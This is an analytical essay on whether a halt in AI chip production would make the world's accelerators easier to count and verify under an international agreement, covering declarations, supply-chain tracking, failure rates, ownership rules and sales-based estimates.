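# Would a halt in chip production make the world's AI accelerators easier to count and verify under an international agreement?

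## The claim, and what counting the chips involves

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which consists of very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions done in parallel. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known examples. Google designs TPUs, Amazon the Trainium series and Huawei the Ascend series. A single chip can cost as much as a new car and draws around 1,000 watts, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. One company, TSMC, made nearly all of them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

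Researchers have drafted several international agreements to restrain the development of the most powerful AI systems, and these drafts rely largely on controlling chips. One common design forbids training runs above a set amount of computation and requires every large group of chips to sit in a monitored data center, where other states can check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives these reasons for starting with hardware: frontier AI requires it, it fills large buildings, an owner can physically keep others away from it, anyone with access can measure it, and few companies have much of it or know how to make it. A trained model has none of these properties because it is a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that the leading openly available models are around a terabyte in size and that proving no copies of a model remain is an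 unsolved problem.

If chip production stopped, the world's stock of AI accelerators would stop growing, and a fixed stock seems easier to count. How much easier depends on what the counting involves.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ in computing power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is less powerful than an H100, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 1.5 of them equal one H100e.

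H100e therefore measures capacity, which can change quite differently from the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were more powerful.

An inspectorate needs both the number of chips and their combined computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Inspectors in a server hall count chips, but the risk from missing chips depends on what someone could do with them. For example, 100,000 missing chips might mean 67,000 H100e if they are Trainium2s or 230,000 H100e if they are TPUv7s. The conversion relies on nominal specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

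### Correct declarations and complete ones

An agreement would begin with a baseline declaration, in which each state lists the accelerators it holds and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that states could start on now. Governments report their data centers and the chips inside, keep this registry up to date, and let inspectors check on site that a random sample of the listed chips is there.

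Such visits test whether a declaration is correct much better than they test whether it is complete. Suppose two divorcing partners each have to list their bank accounts. A lawyer can check that the listed balances are correct by calling the banks, but those calls won't reveal an account at a bank that isn't listed.

Richard Hooper, writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003), recounts that nuclear inspectors used to check whether a state's first report was correct and tacitly assume that it was complete. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s made that assumption untenable. Inspectors check correctness site by site, by balancing the accounts at each declared location. To check completeness, they look at the state as a whole and assess whether its imports, production, research and operating records fit the programme it has declared. Hooper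 adds that they cannot do this without a high level of cooperation from the state, sometimes including access to people and places that it is not legally required to give.

Hooper also treats the completeness of the first declaration as a separate problem from the completeness of later ones. A state could leave chips it already had out of its first declaration, or leave chips that arrived afterwards out of a later one. A halt in production mainly affects the chips that arrive after the first declaration.

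### The argument for a halt

Written out as an argument, the case for expecting an easy count runs roughly as follows.

1. After a halt no new accelerators arrive, so the total is fixed.
2. Most accelerators sit in a small number of large data centers.
3. Governments know where those data centers are, or can readily find out.
4. So states can declare those sites, inspectors can visit them, and the world then knows how many accelerators there are and where.

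Only the premise about new arrivals depends on a halt. The premises about concentration and known sites concern chips already sold, so a halt would not make them true. If they are true, they help inspectors even while production continues.

The evidence for concentration is good. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. There is less public evidence that the sites are known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies but does not identify the buildings where they are kept, which inspectors would need to know. It also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centers covers only a minority of the estimated world stock. Governments may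 know more, because they can demand records that outside researchers cannot.

The argument also leaves out a premise it needs, which is that the chips outside known sites are too few to matter if only "most" are inside them. Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, however large the tracked share. If inspectors located 95% of a stock of 20 million, a million chips would remain untracked. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, so a million would be enough for a hundred clusters of the smaller size or ten of the larger, if one owner could gather them.

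### New chips and old ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding the chips that already exist. This division helps show which part of the work a halt would affect. States would declare most existing chips when they joined the agreement. A search would then look for undeclared chips, and the inspectorate would monitor or dismantle any that were found.

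Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt in chip production as a fallback for tracking new chips. They expect tracking to be sufficient today. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and any factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop production. If tracking broke down altogether, states could halt production everywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be feasible because there are so few chip factories, packaging plants and memory producers, but probably unnecessary because the same small number of plants makes it possible to monitor every chip.

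These jobs depend on each other. If every new chip goes into a monitored site, nothing can replenish a hidden stock, so inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a state enters the agreement. A halt would also bring this benefit, which is probably the best argument for one, but successful tracking brings it with the factories still open. The benefit also depends on declared chips staying where they are, because a state that can move chips out of a declared site can restock a hidden one without any factory. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras and perimeter controls to prevent this. The initial search also has to succeed, because any chips that inspectors miss remain available to whoever hid them. If the combined capacity of those chips is above the agreement's limit, their owner can break the agreement with them alone.

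A halt would make it unnecessary to track new chips, but existing chips would still have to be found. Scher and Thiergart call tracking new chips "comparatively easier", since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them. They write that millions of chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Barnett also judges it "considerably easier" to track new production than chips that companies have "already sold and distributed".

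The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher, Thiergart and Barnett all wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Koopmanschap and Barten based their three-part division on a draft agreement with Scher as lead author. No one has yet tried either kind of tracking on a world scale. The judgment is convincing because of the structure of the supply chain, which readers can check for themselves. TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector at one of these points in the supply chain can record a chip before it has an owner with a reason to hide it. After the sale, chips go to server assemblers, cloud companies, smaller buyers and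 resellers, and an inspector has to work backwards from incomplete paperwork. The main exception on the production side is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Inspectors would need access to that chain as well.

So a halt removes the easier of the two counting jobs and leaves the harder one.

### Three cases to compare

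How much the removal helps depends on what would have happened without it. The unaccounted-for stock is the estimated number of accelerators ever made, minus those that owners have retired and those that inspectors have located. It includes errors in the estimate as well as hidden chips, but the example here ignores those errors. Suppose an agreement begins with 100 units of capacity in the world, of which inspectors locate 95. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in H100e terms in 2025. Another year of growth at that pace would add 200 units.

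- With a *frozen base*, production has stopped. Nothing arrives, and the unaccounted-for stock after a year is still 5.
- With *tracked growth*, the factories run and inspectors follow new chips to declared sites. If they lose 1% of the new capacity, 2 units slip away and the unaccounted-for stock is 7.
- With *untracked growth*, the factories run and nobody follows the chips. If the same 5% of new capacity ends up where inspectors cannot locate it, the unaccounted-for stock is 15.

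Apart from the tripling, the percentages are invented, and the comparison between the cases matters more than the totals. A halt looks much better than untracked growth, and its advantage increases every year, since the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its only advantage over tracked growth is that it avoids the leak. Even a small leak adds up when production is growing this fast, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as tracking improves. The original 5 units remain unlocated in all three cases.

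The effect of a halt on inspections would depend on its cause. A war over Taiwan could close most of TSMC's factories at once, though not Huawei's separate supply chain, and it could also end inspections. Barnett expects that a direct military conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, let alone talks on mutual verification, and might push both sides to develop AI faster. Chips would then be scarce, but nobody would be declaring them. A supply shock, such as the loss of one of the few memory makers, might leave diplomacy intact, but there would be no agreement requiring states to declare their chips, and the shock might end before they had negotiated one.

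The remaining route is a halt agreed between states, the only one of these routes that would bring in inspectors along with the halt. To trust it, each side would need to confirm that the other's factories were idle, which requires access to the same few plants where inspectors could instead record every chip as it was made. States that can verify a halt therefore already have most of what they need to track chips while production grows.

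## Setting the cut-off: what a production halt freezes and what keeps changing

Before anyone can count a frozen stock, the parties have to agree on a date from which the count runs and a list of the hardware it covers. After that the bookkeeping follows a simple balance:

*stock later = stock at the cut-off + chips finished afterwards − chips retired*

After a halt begins, plants could keep finishing chips for months from wafers already in production, some factories might not stop at all, and chips would keep failing at a rate that nobody knows well. The argument for a halt is based on the assumption that no chips are added or lost.

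### Chips finished after the halt

Making an accelerator takes several stages, often in different companies' plants. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits on a silicon wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the finished package goes onto a board and into a server. If a halt closes only the fabs, the later plants can keep processing the parts they already have.

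A count frozen on the day of the last wafer start would miss the chips still in production. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Huawei accelerator. If Nvidia's and Google's chips take about as long, their unfinished chips would amount to roughly 13 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, or about 2.5 million in five months. Broadcom's TPU shipments, at the third-quarter rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, would add another 1.3 million. If the halt also closed the packaging plants, the dies and memory would stay in storage, and anyone with a packaging line could turn them into accelerators later.

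Huawei has shown that a chip maker can keep producing from stockpiled parts after a supplier stops. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. TSMC told Notebookcheck and other outlets that it had halted production and sales of these chips in October 2024. Huawei's output still rose from 507,000 accelerators in 2024, by Patel and colleagues' count, to about 800,000 in 2025. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, supplied some of the dies, but Patel and colleagues judge that output in both years would have been much lower without TSMC's.

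Memory followed a similar course. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. An agreement that announced its cut-off a month ahead would invite the same rush for both parts and finished chips, so the parties would do better to backdate the cut-off.

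The amount left in such a store has to be estimated. Epoch AI starts from the 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for the loss of one package in five during assembly. That leaves roughly 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for 410,000. TrendForce cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose sources described an internal Huawei assessment that its stored memory would cover a full year of production.

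Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made parts will run out during 2026, so little of it would probably be left if an agreement were signed now. But any large chip maker could build a similar stockpile, so the agreement should list finished dies and loose HBM stacks among the items it covers, require them to be declared, and specify who may package them.

Finished chips in transit are easier to handle, because most shipments take weeks rather than months. A US export rule of November 2026 contains a 30-day clause for shipments that were already on their way and meet certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An agreement could set a similar window and count each shipment on arrival, if both sender and receiver report it.

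### Factories that keep running

If war or an earthquake closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, SMIC would still make dies for Huawei, and plants elsewhere that the event spared would also keep producing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, but enough for eight clusters of 100,000 H100s, the larger of the sizes that Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

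Some of this output depends on foreign memory and would end if the rest of the world stopped production. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply. Another 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 510,000 depend on stored or smuggled foreign HBM. So without any foreign memory, Huawei could still make about two thirds as many chips as it does now.

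HBM, rather than the supply of dies, limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all of that capacity for Huawei's accelerators. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is increasing production quickly from a low base, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

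An inspectorate should be wary of relying on such forecasts. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 because it lacked HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. But Huawei designed a chip with slower memory for the stage of running a model that needs the least memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei's total output nearly doubled. The slower-memory chips are weaker for many purposes, but they should still be counted.

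If Taiwan's fabs shut and China's kept producing, the world would add perhaps a million H100e a year, compared with well over 20 million now. Nearly all the new chips would belong to China, so its rivals would find the remaining growth harder to accept than its size suggests. A halt agreed between states would have to cover SMIC and Huawei's own fabs, or let inspectors track their output. Secret fabs are less of a concern for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants capable of making frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

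### Chips that fail

The other term in the balance, chips retired, is harder to observe because what engineers call a failure often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates faults after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, engineers fixed 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same machines. A chip that needs a reset can also return to service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error logs from a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. In one incident, a control processor on a GPU stalled and took the whole server out of use for 23 hours, and a reboot brought it back.

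Failure rates can therefore greatly overstate how many chips have been permanently lost. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as having hardware failures at a rate of 2–5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. If each failure were a lost chip, IBM would lose between a fifth and almost half of its hardware every year.

The most-quoted failure rate has the same weakness, because it treats every interruption as a failed chip. Tom's Hardware derived an annual figure of about 9% from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, in which GPU or memory faults caused 220 interruptions across 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Newer figures give a lower rate even on that assumption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes nearly a third of them to the GPUs or their memory. With eight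 GPUs to a server, that comes to slightly over 3% of GPUs a year.

Other evidence suggests that GPUs last a long time. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Goedecke, cites survival data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of its better-cooled GPUs still worked after three years. The paper also cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, the predecessor of Nvidia's H100. Titan's chips were older and drew less power than today's, and executives have reasons to make their hardware sound durable, so neither piece of evidence settles how long GPUs last in a modern data center.

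In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of installed capacity, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. The fleet was growing fast, so most of its chips were young. After a halt, the fleet would age. The operators of Titan switched it off while it still worked because newer hardware did more for the money. With no newer hardware to buy, owners would repair old chips and keep them running. They would scrap fewer working chips, so a larger share of retirements would be true failures.

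### A frozen base over three years

The calculation below assumes a frozen base of 20 million chips with no additions. The lower failure rate, 1.7% a year, matches 95% survival after three years, as in the better-cooled part of Titan. The higher rate, 9%, comes from Meta's run.

| Years after the halt | Working chips if 1.7% fail each year | Working chips if 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 million | 20.0 million |
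| 1 | 19.7 million | 18.2 million |
| 2 | 19.3 million | 16.6 million |
| 3 | 19.0 million | 15.1 million |

After three years the two estimates are 3.9 million chips apart. Suppose inspectors have located 15 million working chips by then. If chips fail at the higher rate, the inspectors have found nearly all of them, but at the lower rate 4 million working chips are still missing. The true stock has shrunk, but inspectors have become less certain how large it should be.

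They can avoid much of this by starting early. Once a chip is in a declared site's inventory, inspectors can record its failure when it happens instead of assuming a failure rate. The uncertainty then applies only to chips that nobody monitors and to those that failed before the first declaration. The second group may be large. If Epoch AI's 7% and 27% applied to chip counts as well as capacity, between 1.4 and 5.4 million of 20 million chips would already have failed by the first day, mostly without any record inspectors could check.

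### False deaths

Uncertainty about failure rates also gives a state a way to cheat that a production halt would not prevent. Suppose a state declares a million chips and reports that 9% of them failed in the first year, when the true figure was 1.7%. It has written off 90,000 chips, but 73,000 of them still work and can be moved to a hidden site. The reported rate would not look suspicious, because it matches the figure in the press.

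The remedy is to keep every chip in the inventory until an inspector has seen it destroyed. When an operator takes a failed chip out of service, it would record the serial number and put the chip in a sealed store. On their next visit, inspectors would compare the chip with the baseline record, test a sample of the chips reported as failed, and watch the operator crush or shred them all. This system could borrow methods from nuclear inspections, which use unique identifiers and surveillance at declared facilities (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Repair shops would need the same checks as data centers, since a chip sent back to its vendor may return to service anywhere.

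Inspectors should see the whole package destroyed, including the memory. Patel and colleagues describe distributors sending non-functional chips to China with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still attached, to supply the memory. A chip counted as retired can thus provide parts for a new one that adds to the stock.

Whether a chip is "dead" also depends on its owner's standards. The A100 and H100 keep spare rows of memory to replace faulty ones. When the spares in one part of the memory run out, faulty rows there can no longer be replaced, and the engineers whom Cui and colleagues studied swap out GPUs that repeatedly report this failure. Such a GPU may still be useful to someone willing to tolerate crashes. The agreement should therefore count a chip as retired only once it has been physically destroyed, whether or not its owner considers it worth running.

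Tracked growth would need all of these rules too, but a halt would save inspectors some work. Under tracked growth, owners would keep replacing old chips with new ones, which would leave more scrap to watch.

### Which chips count

States could draw up the list by setting a minimum performance per chip, but they would have to agree on how to measure performance. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. A chip's usefulness also depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's 2026 output has nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM, but only 71 times the memory bandwidth. Each state would have reason to argue for whichever measure made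 its own holdings look small.

Defining an accelerator by its components doesn't work well either. A rule that counted only chips with HBM would be easy to apply, but it would exclude all 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned for 2026. A performance threshold low enough to include them would also include Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that uses graphics memory and has similar speed and bandwidth, by Epoch AI's comparison. That card is closely related to gaming cards. If the rule covered those too, inspectors would have to account for cards in private homes and ordinary shops, and a complete count would be impossible.

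Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether someone could use them to break an agreement. This is a sensible starting point for a count, but it makes the halt less complete than it sounds. If factories may keep making gaming cards, they can make better ones, and the uncounted total keeps growing. One compromise would leave single cards uncounted but require a declaration from any site that gathers them in large numbers.

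Older accelerators are easier to leave out, at least at first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2024. The previous generation, Ampere, which includes the A100, made up 21%, and the older Volta only 2%. An inspectorate could drop Volta from its list and avoid searching for a great many chips while missing little computing power. Dropping Ampere would have left out a fifth of the total then, though its share must have fallen since as newer chips arrived.

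A halt would stop that dilution. Old chips would keep their share of the stock, except where they fail sooner than new ones, so inspectors could not come to ignore them as they could in a growing stock. The computing power needed for a dangerous capability may also fall as methods improve, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A cut-off that was reasonable on the day of the halt might then be too high a few years later, and the inspectorate would have to search for chips that nobody had been required to declare. It would be cheaper to set a low threshold for record-keeping from the beginning and reserve inspections for the more powerful chips.

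### Whose chips they are

Suppose a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia from an operator based in Singapore. The accelerators count as Malaysian if the rule goes by location, Singaporean if by ownership, and Chinese if by use. Such rentals are common enough to affect a count by country. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use.

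US export policy has recently moved towards counting chips by user. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took the position that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centers abroad could therefore offer remote access to customers in countries that the chips could not be shipped to without a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Headquarters already mattered for shipments. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May required licenses for chips meant for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, wherever the chips were sent.

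The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this test to remote use. BIS (2026) said it issued the rule to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

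Morrison Foerster describes two details of the rule that would matter to anyone designing a count. The threshold applies across linked data centers, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so if an operator installs chips for a European customer and later transfers them to a Chinese one, the transfer may need a license even though the chips stay in the same racks.

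This makes sense for a licensing system, which deals with one transaction at a time, but it would be an awkward basis for a count. Customers can change from week to week, several can share a chip on the same day, and a parent company's nationality may take research to establish. Inspectors would spend their time reading contracts, and national totals would change even when no hardware moved.

The state where a chip is located should declare it, because a chip can only be in one building at a time and an inspector can check it there. The declaration should also name the chip's owner and main users, so that the parties can still apply limits to companies or countries. All states must follow the same rule. If Malaysia declared only the chips its own companies used and China declared only those on its own soil, chips in Malaysia rented by Chinese companies would appear in neither declaration,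 and both governments could claim to have complied.

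## Estimating the world total from production and sales records

Once states agree on who declares which chips, an inspectorate can add up the declarations. Inspectors can't tell from the total alone whether a state left chips out, so they need a second figure that doesn't depend on the declarations. The sellers can provide one, because a few companies design nearly all accelerators and their accounts record almost every chip before it reaches an owner. Epoch AI uses public information about those accounts to estimate how many chips the companies have sold.

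### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database describes how to estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue.

1. Start with the revenue from AI hardware. Nvidia's "Compute" revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.
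2. Divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia gives partial figures when it reports its earnings, such as $11 billion from its Blackwell generation in the quarter that ended in January 2025.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price. Epoch AI collects prices from the press and from analysts and works with a range, which is $33,000 to $42,000 for the most common early Blackwell product.
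4. Convert the chips to H100e. An early Blackwell counts as about 2.5.

At $37,000 a chip, the $11 billion comes to about 297,000 Blackwells, or 750,000 H100e. The count would be 333,000 at the low end of the price range and 262,000 at the high end, a difference of about 12% either way. That doesn't include uncertainty about how revenue divides between models. The price is uncertain because large buyers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s cost 38% more than the chips alone.

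The conversion to H100e also adds some error. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for model training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and less accurate for uses that depend on memory.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. It estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's statements, because Google buys them through Broadcom. TPUs had no market price in those years, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and allows for Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, along with evidence from large data centers. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

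### The total and its error

By this method, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but only because weaker chips, such as older TPUs and the models that Nvidia made for China, happened to offset the more powerful Blackwells.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world total would reach roughly 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. The calculations below use figures for the end of 2025 because the detailed breakdowns by owner cover that date.

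Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most of them extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The intervals vary a lot between companies, as these examples from Epoch AI's January 2026 data show.

| Chip and quarter | Estimated sales | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, Q3 2024 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 |
| Nvidia B300, Q3 2025 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
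| Google TPU v6e, Q3 2025 | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google TPU v7, Q3 2025 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, Q3 2025 | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2, Q3 2025 | 575,000 | none given |

Epoch AI did not base its narrow interval for Huawei on a revenue model, and it advises readers not to take the interval too literally. It has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, which have no interval because it has no probabilistic model for them.

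If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true total would be between 13 and 30 million H100e. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different chips partly cancel. But some errors don't cancel from one quarter to the next. For example, if Epoch AI's price for a Blackwell is too high, its count of Blackwells is too low in every quarter.

Nvidia's own figures allow one direct test of Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It overestimated Hoppers and underestimated Blackwells, so its combined count was only 2% too low. Because each Blackwell counts for 2.5 Hoppers, the shortfall is larger in H100e, at about 7% (10.7 million against Huang's 11.6 million).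 The comparison is rough because Huang gave round figures. Nvidia is also the company Epoch AI knows most about, so estimates for other companies are probably less accurate. For outsiders with only public sources, getting the world total within 5 to 10% would be a good result.

The database also leaves some chips out. Its figures for Nvidia start in 2022 and those for most other companies in 2024. It omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, manufacturers' unsold stock, and Nvidia's L40, a weaker data-center chip whose 2023 sales one analyst forecast at $2–3 billion. These gaps matter little for a study of AI progress, but an inspectorate with a low threshold for record-keeping would have to add the missing chips.

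A larger difficulty is that companies take time to install the chips they buy. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were. Inspectors who compared sales with working data centers then would have found between a fifth and two fifths of the world's capacity missing, even if nobody had hidden anything. They would also need to count the chips in warehouses, server assemblers' stock and half-finished data halls.

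### Who bought the chips

Inspectors also need to know which companies to ask. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's chips to Amazon and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia discloses only that about half its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies.

Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and then compares the results with each company's spending on equipment and buildings. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI raised that share to about 13% for 2025, because a constant share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI build-out.

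The remainder goes into a category labeled "Other". Nobody has measured this category directly, so errors in the other categories carry over into it. For example, Epoch AI assigns Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue, but Epoch's rough calculation from Microsoft's investment spending gives 18%. Using the lower share would move about 180,000 H100e from Microsoft to "Other" for the first three quarters of 2025 alone.

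Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from this ownership data. They count 15.7 million of the world total of 20.2 million as traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some smaller known companies and some unknown.

They describe these as numbers of chips, but the unit is H100e, as the Chinese figure of 1.12 million shows. In Epoch AI's January data, Huawei's accelerators and the models that Nvidia made for China add up to about 3.0 million physical chips but only 1.09 million H100e. About half of those chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules and count as 0.15 H100e each. The Chinese figure also fits Epoch AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese customers own just over 5% of the world's computing power.

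The mix-up doesn't affect the world total, where the two units happen to agree, but it could badly mislead inspectors in China. If they expected 1.12 million chips, China could declare its 1.12 million weakest chips and leave nearly 1.9 million better ones undeclared, and the count would appear to match.

The owners in the "Other" category are probably not hard to identify. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories. The largest of the specialized cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centers in operation, and Epoch AI thinks it probably owned more computing power than Elon Musk's xAI. But there are at least dozens of smaller cloud companies, and each would need its own inquiry.

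### Subtracting what inspectors have found

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures give a first version of the unaccounted-for stock:

*20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million H100e without a named owner*

Subtracting the 1.12 million attributed to China leaves 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving "on the order of a million", which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

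This limit assumes that the named companies don't hide chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, but the estimate doesn't show which buildings they are in, and Google or its government could leave some of them out of a declaration. The remainder is much larger if chips are subtracted by known location instead of by owner. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centers covers sites with about 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, or 3 million, which leaves 17.2 million outside the catalogue. Declarations should reduce that figure quickly, since most owners know where their chips are.

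Resale leaves some chips recorded under the wrong buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips in China amounted to 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025. These chips are already in the world total because Nvidia counted them as sales.

Epoch AI's total also includes chips that have since failed, so inspectors must allow for failures in both the world total and the named companies' holdings. Epoch AI's central estimate for lost capacity is 7%. If 7% of all chips have failed, the expected world total drops from 20.2 to 18.8 million H100e, and inspectors who visit every named company find 14.6 million instead of 15.7 million, a difference of 4.2 million from the reduced total. If the inspectors forgot to reduce the world total, they would report 5.6 million missing.

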